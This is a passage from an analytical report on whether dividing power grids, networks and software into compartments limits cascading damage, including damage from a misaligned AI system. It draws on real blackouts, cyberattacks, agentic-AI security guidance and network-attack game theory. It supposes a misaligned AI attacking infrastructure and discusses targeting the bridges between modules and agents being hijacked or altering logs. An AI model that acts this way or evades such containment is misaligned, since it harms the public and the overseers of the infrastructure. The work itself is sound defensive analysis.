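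The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before blacked out a European grid. Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth on an alternating-current line without delivering energy. As the voltage in Spain rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Spain lost over 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds, and then the peninsula's remaining generators fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

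According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the Spanish and Portuguese grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe's at 12:33:19, and all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21. A direct-current link to France kept working for another two or three seconds.

Protective devices disconnected the lines to France, which kept the loss of synchronism from spreading further into the European grid, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). A small area of France near the border had a brief disruption, and there were no significant effects in other countries.

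The evidence is less clear on whether the separation also worsened the collapse in Iberia. T&D World reports that the peninsula's power shortage grew after the separation and that the frequency fell further. Iberia had lost outside help, and the direct-current link was still exporting power from Spain, which can only have deepened the shortage. But the order of events suggests that the separation did not cause the collapse. Generators were already disconnecting in a chain, and the peninsula was already out of step two seconds before the lines opened. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia (heavy spinning machinery that slows changes in frequency) would not have kept Iberia in step. The separation therefore probably helped France more than it hurt Iberia. It saved France from a serious disturbance and may have brought forward a collapse in Iberia that was coming anyway.

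The connection to France also played a part. In the half hour before the blackout, operators twice saw power oscillations, and the second was a known pattern in which whole regions of the European grid swing against each other. The operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports to France, changing how the direct-current link worked and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but these steps raised the voltage in Iberia. The long-distance connection therefore helped create the conditions for a local failure, even though the failure did not travel along it.

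After the collapse, engineers restored the grid partly by restarting power stations inside Spain and partly by bringing in power through the connections with France and Morocco. Several of the internal restarts failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. The Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) called the interconnection crucial to the recovery and argued for strengthening it. According to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that doubling its capacity would neither have stopped the blackout nor sped up the recovery. These positions are compatible because a dead grid needs some live connection to restart from, but doubling that connection's capacity may add little.

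Nothing stopped the failure from spreading across the peninsula. No generator in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18, yet the whole country lost power seconds later. Load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it was meant for a shortage of generation, not excessive voltage. Red Eléctrica concluded that the grid's defence systems cannot isolate an incident of this kind.

### NotPetya

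In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The United States and several other governments attributed it to the Russian military. NotPetya entered through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so any company that used the program for its Ukrainian business could be exposed. Many victims had flat networks, with few internal boundaries, so a computer in one office could reach most other computers on the network.

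The shipping company Maersk was among the worst hit. It had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and the attack disrupted its port terminals in several countries. It simultaneously lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network. One server in Ghana survived because a local power cut had happened to take it offline, and Maersk used it to rebuild the rest. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

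NotPetya shows how far malware can spread when boundaries are missing, but it is much weaker evidence of how well boundaries would have worked. The machine in Ghana is evidence that cutting a system off completely protects it, at least while it stays cut off. That machine was a negligible share of Maersk's equipment, so its survival hardly reduced the initial damage. It was valuable because the recovery could start from it, as it could from the part of western New York's grid that stayed up in the 2003 blackout.

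### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

The farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids, but they kept generating electricity. The attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. CERT Polska found that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

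This is a good result for small, scattered sites, but separation only partly explains it. Unlike the incident in the example of 1,000 sites, this one started in at least 30 places at once. The distance between the farms did not limit the number affected, because they had much of the same equipment and similar security weaknesses, so a way into one was often a way into others. The consequences were limited because 30 farms together supplied too little power to matter to the national grid. An attack on several hundred might have had a different result.

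Boundaries between computer networks had a mixed record. Many farms had divided their internal networks, but this gave little protection because the attackers controlled the device that enforced the division. Polish grid companies usually allow only a narrow data link between a farm and their own control systems, which makes it harder for an attacker to move from one to the other. This is a reason to expect containment, but it doesn't show that the link blocked an actual attempt. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers could move freely through the organization's systems, and the plant escaped the destructive program because security software detected and blocked it.

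The attackers also hit a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that they reached it through a private mobile network that allowed any device on it to contact any other. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators reacted quickly, the outage was short and the heat stayed on. Surveys of organizations with similar networks found that this configuration was common in Poland, so operators elsewhere may also be relying on separation that does not exist.

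### How much so few cases can support

These five cases are known because they were large. Short, local outages happen fairly often, but a fault that stops at the next substation doesn't get a large expert investigation. The number and proportion of failures that boundaries stopped are therefore unknown, and the five cases probably make separation look less effective than it is.

Other gaps in the record could make separation look more or less effective than it was. UCTE praised its members' countermeasures in 2006, but relied on information from those members that its investigators did not audit. Investigators of the 2003 blackout received no useful explanation for 40% of the generators that went offline during or after the cascade. The attackers in Poland erased many of the records on the devices they damaged, and the public learned of the second plant only in August 2026.

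We also can't observe how any of these events would have gone if the connections had stayed in place. Simulation can partly fill this gap. The investigators of the 2003 blackout built a model that matched the real measurements very closely, which let them test what would have happened under other conditions. But the close match lasted only until 16:10:40, five seconds before the north-east broke away. The model is therefore least reliable for the period that would reveal most about the effects of separation, which is one reason the comparison within Québec is so useful.

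For accidents, the cases support the premise that division can keep damage local. In 2003 and again in 2025, a split in the grid stopped a loss of step from spreading, because generators cannot pull each other out of step once no alternating-current line joins them. But none of the cases establishes an upper limit on the damage. The 2003 boundary ran wherever the lines happened to open, and the 2025 boundary left two whole countries on the side that lost power. The Task Force also reports that large disturbances are more common than a normal distribution would predict, so the worst blackout so far is a poor guide to how bad one could be.

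The evidence on deliberate attacks is more limited and less encouraging. In both computer attacks, the attackers got into many places through something the victims had in common, and neither attack tested a well-divided system against someone determined to cross its boundaries. Much of the destruction at the farms in Poland appears to have been automated, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to the others in that part of the network. A more adaptable attacker would have moved on to the next device, or waited for a day when the grid had less power to spare.

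## What separation costs

The third premise is that a divided system works well enough for its operators to keep it. Windows NT in the 1990s is a small counterexample. Microsoft first kept the system's graphics software in its own compartment, then ended the separation in version 4.0 because it made the system too slow. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Software Compartmentalization*, call this a textbook case of separation being abandoned for performance reasons.

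Separation has other drawbacks besides lost speed. Separate regions cannot share reserves, separate organizations duplicate equipment and staff, and people on opposite sides of a boundary trade less and exchange information more slowly. The simulated springtail populations were also smaller in divided networks when nothing disturbed them. The size of the loss depends mostly on which connections an infrastructure's operators cut.

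### Reserves that regions cannot share

Power companies keep spare generating capacity for times when demand exceeds the forecast or a power station fails. Neighbouring regions can share this reserve because they seldom all need it at once. Suppose demand in each of 16 regions varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and each region keeps three standard deviations, or 300 MW, in reserve. Together they hold 4,800 MW. If their fluctuations are independent, the variances add, so total demand has a standard deviation of √16 × 100 = 400 MW, and a shared reserve of three standard deviations is 1,200 MW. For n such regions, separation multiplies the total reserve needed by √n.

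Correlated demand shrinks this advantage. If every pair of regions has the same correlation ρ, the shared reserve has to be 300 × √(16(1 + 15ρ)) MW:

| Correlation between regions | Shared reserve | Separate reserves, as a multiple of the shared one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 MW | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | about 1,900 MW | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | about 3,500 MW | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4,800 MW | 1.0 |

Neighbours with the same weather gain little from sharing, and a cold spell that covers all of them can make sharing nearly useless when they need it most.

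The regions could also separate only partly. If they form four compartments of four regions and share reserves within each, every compartment needs 600 MW of reserve, for a total of 2,400 MW. With m equal compartments and independent fluctuations, the total reserve grows in proportion to √m, while the largest loss from an incident confined to one compartment falls in proportion to 1/m. Going from one compartment to four adds 1,200 MW of reserve and cuts that loss from 100% to 25%, while going from four to 16 adds another 2,400 MW and cuts it only to 6.25%. The first few divisions therefore reduce the loss by far the most per megawatt of added reserve, although the best number of compartments also depends on how an opponent would attack.

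Regions could instead stay connected and separate only in an emergency. They would keep the benefits of trade but still need the larger reserves, because each would have to rely on its own after separating.

### Electricity trade in Europe

Trade between regions can be worth much more than shared reserves. Fransen (2026), in *EU market integration & South East Europe*, a presentation for the EU's energy regulation agency, ACER, puts the benefit of cross-border electricity trade at about €32 billion in 2025, or roughly €70 for each EU resident. Grid operators and power exchanges calculated this figure by comparing the connected markets with hypothetical ones in which no electricity crossed a border. Fransen warns that such figures express market efficiency in money terms and should not be read as actual monetary gains. The figure also assumes a sudden separation. Countries that had always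 been isolated would have built different power stations, so the cost of a gradual separation could be quite different.

Partial separation would cost less. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Evolution of prices and convergence in the electricity sector* (2021) cites a forecast that closer integration could be worth up to €40 billion a year by 2030, or €5 billion less if countries cooperated poorly and some sought more security of supply at home. Sharing balancing reserves, which correct short-term differences between supply and demand, would account for at most €0.5 billion of this. That figure now looks low, since ACER's *EU electricity market integration* (2025) puts the benefits of integrating balancing markets at €1.6 billion. Even so, most of the value seems to come from ordinary trade. Countries could keep that trade and hold their own balancing reserves at a fairly modest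 cost, although a country that wanted to run alone for days would need far more than these reserves.

The cost of weak connections can also be concentrated in a few hours. In the summer of 2024, evening electricity prices in south-eastern Europe reached €1,000 per megawatt-hour. Fransen gives two main causes. The region had too little flexible generation to replace solar power after sunset, and limited cross-border capacity, partly due to planned outages, kept it from importing more of the cheaper electricity available elsewhere in the EU.

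### Texas in February 2021

Most of Texas has its own power grid, which connects to its neighbours only through a few direct-current links. In February 2021 these could import roughly 1,200 MW. When a winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment that month, the grid's operator, ERCOT, ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for days, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

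The grids just to the north and east faced the same storm and also had to cut off customers, but they cut much less power, and for hours rather than days. They could import up to about 13,000 MW from regions farther east, where the weather was milder. Texas had no comparable access to power from outside the storm.

Weak links to other grids made the shortage worse but did not cause it. Texas would have needed many times more import capacity to avoid the power cuts altogether, and its nearest neighbours had nothing to spare. El Paso, which belongs to the western grid, hardly lost power, but its utility had also prepared its power stations for cold weather after a freeze in 2011. Comparing El Paso with the rest of Texas therefore can't show how much the connection helped.

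Most of Texas has nevertheless stayed separate, largely because the state's politicians want to keep its grid free of most federal regulation. This complicates the third premise. Operators may reconnect a divided system because separation costs too much, but a boundary that made a disaster worse can still remain in place if the people who could remove it value it for another reason.

### Duplicated services in ring-fenced banks

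Since 2019, the largest UK banking groups have had to separate their retail banks, which hold ordinary customers' deposits, from their investment banking. This "ring-fencing" is meant to stop losses in one business from bringing down the other. According to London South East, it now applies to five groups: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK.

Much of the cost comes from duplicating functions such as boards, funding arrangements and support services. The commission that proposed the fence in 2011 expected its whole package of reforms to cost UK banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year before tax. That figure is a forecast and includes the cost of higher capital requirements, so it is a poor guide to what the fence alone costs.

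In May 2026, after a review, the Treasury decided to keep the ring-fence but loosen it. One change would let retail banks use a limited part of their balance sheets for riskier business lending. City AM's *Rachel Reeves reforms ring-fencing in boost to Natwest and Lloyds* reports the Treasury's estimate that this would provide up to £80 billion for growing companies. That figure isn't a measure of what the ring-fence has cost the economy, because other lenders would have financed some of those companies anyway, and the benefit of a loan is only what the borrower gains beyond the cost of borrowing.

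Another change would let banks share computer systems, data processing and compliance staff across the ring-fence. PwC (2026) expects this to simplify the banks' operations and reduce their costs. The fence would still protect depositors from bad investments, but it would offer much less protection against a fault or a misaligned AI system in the shared computers. FStech's *UK Treasury waters down post-2008 ringfencing regulations* quotes the Treasury's general view that links within the financial system are "associated with higher levels of contagion and systemic risk".

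According to London South East, some banks argue that later reforms have made the ring-fence redundant, while Barclays alone opposes significant changes. The government has kept the ring-fence, so the third premise has held for this boundary so far, but cost pressure is reopening some of the connections that matter most for AI.

### Slower exchange and fewer partners

A network can become more valuable as more of its members can reach each other. The 1,000 sites in the running example form 499,500 possible pairs. Dividing them into 20 isolated compartments of 50 leaves only 24,500 pairs that can reach each other, about 5% of the original number. If every pair were equally valuable, this division would destroy about 95% of the network's value. The real loss would usually be much smaller, because most pairs never exchange anything and designers can put the sites that depend on each other most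 in the same compartment.

Stupak (2023), in *Secure and efficient networks*, models the choice between direct connections and security as a game. A defender links a set of nodes, and each node's value equals its number of links. An attacker studies the network and strikes one node while the defender guards one or more others. The most secure connected network is a star, in which every outer node links only to a well-guarded centre, but messages between outer nodes must then pass through it.

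Suppose a network has ten nodes, links are free, and a defender can guard one node. Each node is worth one unit per link. A star network, in which one central node links to each of the other nine, is worth 18 units and loses about 1 on average if both sides play their best strategies. A network in which every node links to every other is worth 90 units and loses 8.1 on average. It is less secure than the star, but it leaves the defender with about 82 units instead of 17. When links cost money, Stupak finds that the best design often lies between these two, with a fully connected core and a sparse periphery.

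This result assumes that value rises with every link and that the defender loses only one node in a successful attack. Both assumptions favour connection. If damage spread from node to node, the densely connected design could lose everything.

### Computing overhead

Boundaries inside software also take time and labour. After reviewing 211 research works and 61 systems in use, Lefeuvre and colleagues concluded that the real performance overhead of compartmentalization remains "exceedingly hard to quantify". Researchers usually measure how long a program takes to switch between compartments and leave out other sources of overhead, such as checking the data that passes between them.

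Measurements of individual systems vary widely:

- *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) isolates the code and data of parties who don't trust each other. The isolation layer slowed a matrix calculation by about 5%.
- *Space-Control* (2026) separates programs that share memory across several computers. Its overhead averaged 7.3% with one computer and 12.1% with eight.
- *Akira* (2026) divides a small operating system for embedded devices, such as the controllers inside machines. Isolation added about 36% with one method and 51% to 61% with another.

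Measurements of how much isolation slows programs can be wrong. One research team reported that a memory-protection feature of some Arm chips made isolated programs up to 1.34 times as fast. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) traced this speedup to two bugs and found slowdowns of up to 3.65 times instead.

Separation can slow one step without slowing the whole system. *Enabling Security on the Edge* (2025) describes a divided network program in which crossing into a compartment added about 125 nanoseconds and waiting for a lock that two compartments shared added about 19,000. The program still used the hardware's full bandwidth, because neither delay was the bottleneck. Boundaries between substations or offices should usually slow a system even less, because data crosses them far less often than it crosses boundaries inside a program.

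The labour of dividing software into compartments may be the bigger obstacle. In a 2024 review, Lefeuvre and colleagues found that fewer than 56 of 1,520 widely installed programs for Debian, a version of Linux, were compartmentalized. Developers almost always chose and maintained the boundaries by hand, and most programs had only two or three compartments. AI coding agents could not yet do much of this work when the review appeared, so the labour required may since have fallen considerably.

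### Roads that are both efficient and resilient

In *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017) tested whether operators always have to choose between efficiency and resilience, as these examples might suggest. They modeled the road networks of 40 US urban areas, estimated where people commute, and calculated the average annual delay per commuter. They adjusted the model to match observed delays in 20 areas, then compared its predictions with observed delays in the other 20 and found a correlation of 0.63.

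The researchers then disabled a random 5% of road links in each area by cutting their speed to 1 km/h. Delays rose by 9.5% in Los Angeles and by 56% in San Francisco, although the two had similar delays on normal days. Virginia Beach and Jacksonville normally had little congestion but had much more after the disruption. Salt Lake City was the most resilient of the 40 areas.

The correlation between areas' normal delays and their additional delays was 0.49, so the more efficient areas, those with shorter normal delays, tended to be slightly more resilient as well. If efficiency came at the expense of resilience, the correlation would be negative. Ganin and colleagues treat 0.49 as low and describe the two qualities as independent, but it is a moderate positive correlation.

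This is good evidence against a universal trade-off but weak support for compartments. The resilient road networks had alternative routes, which come from extra connections, and dividing a network into compartments removes connections. The disruptions were also random, and comparing cities doesn't show what it would cost to make one of them more resilient.

### Who pays and who benefits

The owner of a system bears most of the cost of separating it, but much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a water company could separate its control computers from its office network for €3 million a year. This would reduce the company's own expected losses by €1 million a year and those of its customers and neighbours by €9 million. Society as a whole would gain €7 million a year, but the company would lose €2 million, so it has a financial reason not to separate them. Regulation, liability for damage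 or a subsidy could change that.

Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that the operators most exposed to sabotage also have the strongest short-term incentives to stay connected. Connection saves money immediately, while the value of resilience is hard to measure until a disaster happens. Steffenson works at Idaho National Laboratory, which develops and promotes methods for designing systems so that a digital attacker can't cause the worst consequences, so the essay is partly advocacy. But its account of the incentives is plausible, and it agrees with the earlier sandpile result that an owner can protect its own grid by adding links that make the region's largest cascades bigger.

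Owners can also separate too much. EU rules require grid operators to make at least 70% of the capacity on important lines available for cross-border trade. ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025) estimates that full compliance in 13 central European countries would have been worth €580 million in 2024, but that operators achieved only 40% of this gain. Some of the benefits of this trade go to other countries, while each operator has to manage congestion on its own lines. So private incentives don't always favour connection, and a regulator would have to consider each kind of link separately.

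### AI agents with wide access

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). In the Australian Signals Directorate's version, the agencies advise organizations to prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

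The agencies want organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains, stopping agents from changing their own logs, and requiring human approval for actions that could do serious harm. They also suggest that before giving an agent a low-value task, an organization consider eliminating the task.

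One of their hypothetical examples shows why organizations may ignore this advice. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and, "to reduce friction", gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

Having people approve an agent's work takes time. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks a day that would each take an employee 20 minutes. If someone has to spend five minutes approving each one, the approvals take more than eight hours a day and use up a quarter of the time saved. A company that drops the approvals gets the whole saving immediately, and its competitors may feel pressure to do the same. If the agent later causes harm, customers and suppliers will bear some of it. The agencies themselves note that agents increasingly operate in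 critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work, which is hard to reconcile with using them only for low-risk tasks.

However, containment can sometimes make an agent more useful. The sandbox around Codex CLI, for example, removes the need for constant approval. A company might let an agent act freely inside one compartment and require approval only when it needs to reach another. If most tasks stay within one compartment, this would still avoid most approval requests.

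### Cheap insurance or an expensive sacrifice

Supporters of separation can compare it to insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back. Critics can reply that connection brings large benefits every year, while a catastrophe caused by an AI system may never happen. Which side is right depends on the cost of the particular design and on the probability and size of the loss it would prevent.

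Giving up all cross-border electricity trade would cost Europe €32 billion a year. By a rough comparison with the 2003 blackout, which cost the United States up to $10 billion, this would pay off only if it prevented at least two blackouts of that size every year, even after allowing for inflation. As protection against ordinary failures, it would cost far more than it saved.

A much larger disaster could change the answer. Suppose a misaligned AI system could cause €1.8 trillion of damage, about a tenth of the EU's annual economic output, in an undivided Europe, and that 20 compartments would limit the damage to €90 billion, or 5%. Separation would then save €1.71 trillion per incident. At a cost of €32 billion a year, it would be worthwhile if the annual probability of such an incident exceeded about 1.9%.

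A design that kept the trade, gave up only the shared balancing markets and separated the grid in an emergency might cost closer to €1.6 billion a year, plus extra equipment and reserves. If it worked equally well and we ignore those extras, it would be worthwhile at an annual probability of 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably, and the €1.8 trillion is only an assumption. But the twentyfold difference between the two thresholds is a strong reason to look first for connections that are cheap to cut, such as an office computer's access to a control room. The case for cutting trade or power lines permanently is much weaker. The cheaper design for the grid, however, gives no protection if the emergency cut comes too late.

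## Random failures compared with chosen attacks

The fourth premise is that compartments still limit the damage when an opponent chooses where to strike. The blackouts are weak evidence on this point because nobody chose where they started, and most of the simulated cascades began at random sites.

In a random failure, every site is equally likely to go down, however important it is. In a fixed targeted attack, an attacker studies the network, lists targets and works through the list without revising it. An adaptive adversary also studies the network first but revises its targets during the attack. A design that copes well with random failures may do badly against a deliberate attacker. Some researchers have concluded that dividing a network makes it easier to attack.

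### Hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) examines scale-free networks, in which the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k. If that power is 3, nodes with 100 links are a thousandth as common as nodes with ten. A large network therefore has a few hubs with very many links, while most nodes have only a few. Albert and colleagues found that such networks tolerate random losses very well but are extremely vulnerable to an attacker who removes the hubs. A later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, reports that a sample of 325,729 web pages held together under high rates of random failure but fell apart once an attack had removed 6.7% of the pages.

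A rough formula shows why hubs matter so much. Follow a random link to the node at its end and count that node's other links. Their average number is κ − 1, where κ is the average of the squared number of links per node, divided by the average number of links. If a share f of all nodes fails at random, about (1 − f)(κ − 1) of those other links still lead to working nodes. The network falls apart when this number drops below 1, much as contagion dies out below its threshold, so the critical share is

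f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

Squaring the number of links gives hubs a great deal of weight. Requião da Cunha, González-Avella and Gonçalves (2015), in *Complex networks vulnerability to module-based attacks*, report the necessary figures for several real networks. In a sample of Twitter, users had 2.8 links on average, but the average of the squared link counts was 108. That makes κ about 38, so roughly 97% of users would have to disappear at random before the network fell apart. The power grid of the western United States has a similar average of 2.7 links per node, but its average square is only 10, which gives a critical share of about 64%. The real figure for the grid is probably lower, because the formula assumes that links are otherwise random and a power grid's links are not.

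The grid has no large hubs, so an attacker gains much less by removing its best-connected nodes. Its weak points are the links between its modules.

### Bridges

Requião da Cunha and colleagues designed an attack on these links. A program sorts the nodes into modules by looking for densely linked groups. It then takes the nodes that have links to other modules and ranks them by betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node. The attack removes nodes in this order, always from the largest piece of the network that is still connected. It skips any node whose neighbours in other modules have all been removed. The program ranks the nodes only once, so this is a fixed attack.

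The researchers tried the attack on maps of ten real networks. Four were infrastructure (the western US power grid, European roads, US airports and a set of airline routes), three were biological and three were social. The attack always broke up the network more efficiently than removing nodes by betweenness alone. On the power grid, it removed 164 of the 4,941 nodes and left no connected piece with more than 197. When the researchers instead chose the same number of nodes by how many links they had or by betweenness, more than 3,800 nodes remained connected.

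The attack works well on modular networks because they have few bridges between modules. Of the grid's 6,594 links, 3.4%, or about 224, ran between modules. Removing the node at one end of each would separate all the modules, and this takes fewer than 224 removals because some nodes have several such links. Across the ten networks, the share of bridging links fell almost linearly as modularity rose (correlation −0.95). Among US airports, which have low modularity, 36% of links ran between modules, so there was no short list of bridges to attack.

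*Empirical determination of the optimum attack for fragmentation of modular networks* (de Abreu, Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2018) tested how close such attacks come to the best possible one. The study generated 157 networks of 100 nodes each and tried every way of removing five nodes, about 75 million combinations per network. In one network with a modularity of 0.81, the most damaging choice left only 21 nodes connected. Across all the networks, removing five nodes at random had about a one-in-a-million chance of leaving 20 or fewer connected. Experience with random failures would therefore almost never reveal the worst case.

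Near-optimal attacks were also easier to find on more modular networks. Below a modularity of about 0.7, simple rules for choosing targets did little better than random choice. At the highest values, removal by betweenness and the attack on bridges both came very close to the best possible result. The running example of 1,000 sites in 20 equal compartments would have a modularity of 0.90 if 5% of links crossed between compartments, which is well within the fragile range. However, the experiment was small, and all the networks averaged three links per node.

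An attacker can also recalculate the ranking after each removal, which network researchers call an adaptive attack, although it responds only to the damage done so far, not to the defender's actions. *Performance of attack strategies on modular networks* (Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2016) compared adaptive attacks with the fixed list of bridges on ten artificial networks and a map of the European power grid. In highly modular networks, the fixed list did more damage than adaptive removal of hubs and about as much as adaptive removal by betweenness. An attacker who knows the modules of such a network therefore loses little by planning every removal in advance, which would suit malicious software that has to act without further instructions.

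The fixed list did far better than either adaptive attack on a score that divides damage by computing time, but saving seconds of computing matters little to an attacker with days to plan. More importantly, Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves recommend the opposite of dividing a power grid into compartments. They suggest making grids safer by lowering their modularity, rewiring some links within modules so that more nodes connect one module to another.

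### When separation is the damage

The two recommendations conflict because they rest on different measures of damage. Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves consider a network to have failed once all its modules are separated. The attack on the US grid removed only 3% of the nodes and split the grid into its modules, leaving nearly everything inside them intact. The largest remaining piece was about the size of the largest module, which held 4% of the grid. The harm from this separation depends on whether the modules can run alone, as with the connecting nodes in Shai and colleagues' model.

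The running example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that one site in each of the 20 compartments handles all its outside connections, and compare two attacks:

| Attack | Undivided, with many links | 20 compartments that can run alone | 20 compartments that need each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the 20 connecting sites, or any 20 in the undivided design; nothing spreads | 2% lost | 2% lost | Up to 100% out of service |
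| Releases something that spreads from one site | 100% lost | 5% lost | 5% destroyed, plus service that depended on it |

The studies of bridges describe the first attack and the last column. Their results are a strong objection to compartments that can't run alone, but not to division as a defence against harm that spreads. A misaligned AI system might use either kind of attack, or start with one and use the other to hinder recovery.

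### Games between a designer and an adversary

Economists have studied the same problem as a game in which a designer moves first, choosing the links and sometimes which nodes to defend. The adversary sees these choices and then makes the most damaging attack it can. To find the best design, economists work backwards, identifying the worst attack on each possible network and then choosing the network where that attack does the least harm. Stupak's game about direct connections and security had the same form.

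*Network Design and Defence* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2012) assumes that attacks do not spread. The adversary removes up to k nodes, links cost money, and a defended node is invulnerable. In the simplest version, the designer gains only if all surviving nodes can still reach each other. If the designer builds a network without defences, every node needs at least k + 1 links, because the adversary could otherwise isolate a node by removing its neighbours. With six nodes and two attacks, this takes nine links. A star with a defended centre needs only five, so it is cheaper if defending the centre costs less than four links. In this game, the designer protects the network by adding links or defending the centre, never by dividing the network.

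The star also shows how much more damage an attacker can do by choosing a target. If five nodes fail at random in an undefended star of 1,000, there is a 99.5% chance that the centre survives and the remaining nodes stay connected. A deliberate attacker can disconnect all the other nodes with one strike on the centre.

Goyal and Vigier's *Robust Networks* makes the opposite assumption, that a successful attack destroys every undefended node it can reach. Without defences, the designer's best choice is to divide the network into equal components with no links between them. If the adversary can make *a* attacks, the designer needs at least *a* + 1 components for anything to survive. The components should be equal because the adversary would attack the largest, and the designer could save a node by moving it out of that component. Only one component may be smaller, when the nodes don't divide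 evenly. More attacks lead to more and smaller components, and once the adversary can attack half the nodes, the designer does best with no links at all.

The result holds only if a component's value grows faster than its size, so that joining two components adds value. It also assumes that nothing crosses between components and that the designer knows how many attacks to expect. Dziubiński and Goyal describe the two models as opposite extremes, with no contagion in theirs and perfect contagion in Goyal and Vigier's. Real attacks probably fall between the two.

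When compartments are equal in size, an attacker gains little by choosing which ones to hit. In the running example with perfect boundaries, a single incident destroys 5% of the sites whether it is random or chosen. Five random incidents hit about 4.5 different compartments on average and destroy 23% of the sites, compared with 25% for five chosen ones. If one compartment instead has 240 sites and the other 19 have 40 each, a random incident destroys 8.8% of all sites on average, but an attacker who picks the large compartment destroys 24%. Real infrastructure is usually uneven, since a capital city's grid or a major data centre can't easily be made as small as the other compartments.

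With many attacks, choosing the targets increases the damage even in the equal design. Twenty random incidents would destroy about 64% of the sites on average, because several would hit the same compartments, while twenty chosen attacks would destroy all the sites.

### Defended centres

Goyal and Vigier get a different answer when the designer has defences and must keep the network connected. If both sides' budgets are small relative to the number of nodes, the best design is a star with every defence at its centre. A centre defended with *d* units survives an attack of *a* units with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*), and unless it falls, it stops harm from spreading between the outer nodes. The adversary also concentrates on the centre, so the network either survives whole or is lost entirely. Albert and colleagues found that hubs make networks vulnerable to attack, but Goyal and Vigier point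 out that a defender can also stop contagion at a hub.

The star is best on average, but it risks losing everything. Suppose each side has four units. The star survives intact half the time and loses everything the other half. The designer could instead use two linked centres, each with half of the outer nodes and half of the defences. If the adversary also divides its attack equally, the network loses everything a quarter of the time, keeps half its nodes half the time and survives intact a quarter of the time. The average number of surviving nodes is the same. But if value grows with the square of the number of connected nodes, the star keeps 50% of its value on average and the two centres keep 37.5%. A designer who cared most about avoiding total loss would still choose the two centres.

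Splitting the network into fully separate groups would limit the loss even without defences. If the designer splits 24 nodes into eight groups of three, four attacks always leave 12 nodes. The star also keeps 12 on average, but may keep none. When a group's value is the square of its size, though, the separate groups are worth much less, because the four that survive have only 6.25% of the value of the intact 24-node network.

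The star does even better if the adversary must attack without seeing the network. A designer can then pick the centre at random, and four attacks on 1,000 nodes have at most a 0.4% chance of hitting it. Secrecy is less useful against an AI system that helps run the infrastructure, because the system may already know the network's layout.

Planning for the worst case is useful for natural disasters as well as deliberate attacks. In *How do you defend a network?*, Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) identify the sets of nodes whose loss would split an existing network. They point out that the same model describes both an intelligent adversary and a defender preparing for the worst natural disaster. The best defence either protects at least one node in every such set that is worth attacking or protects all nodes. These key nodes usually differ from those ranked most central by standard measures. A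 limit on damage that holds against the best possible attack also holds for any accident of the same size, but a network's good record with accidents is little evidence that it will withstand attacks.

### How many compartments?

A simplified version of Goyal and Vigier's first game shows what determines the best number of compartments. Divide n sites equally into m compartments with no links between them. An adversary makes k attacks, each of which destroys one compartment. Let a compartment's value be the square of its size, which is reasonable if value depends on how many pairs of sites can reach each other. The m − k surviving compartments are then worth

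V = (m − k)(n/m)².

With more compartments, a larger share of sites survives, but each surviving site can reach fewer others. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m² = 2m(m − k), so V is greatest at m = 2k. The designer does best with twice as many compartments as attacks, and should expect to lose half of them. This matches Goyal and Vigier's example with 24 nodes, where the best design has four components for two attacks and eight for four attacks.

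As a share of the undivided network's value, the best result is 1/(4k). One attack leaves at most 25% and five leave at most 5%:

| Compartments | Squared value with no attack | After one attack | After five attacks | Sites left after one attack | Sites left after five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 5% | 90% | 50% |
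| 20 | 5% | 4.75% | 3.75% | 95% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99% | 0.95% | 99% | 95% |

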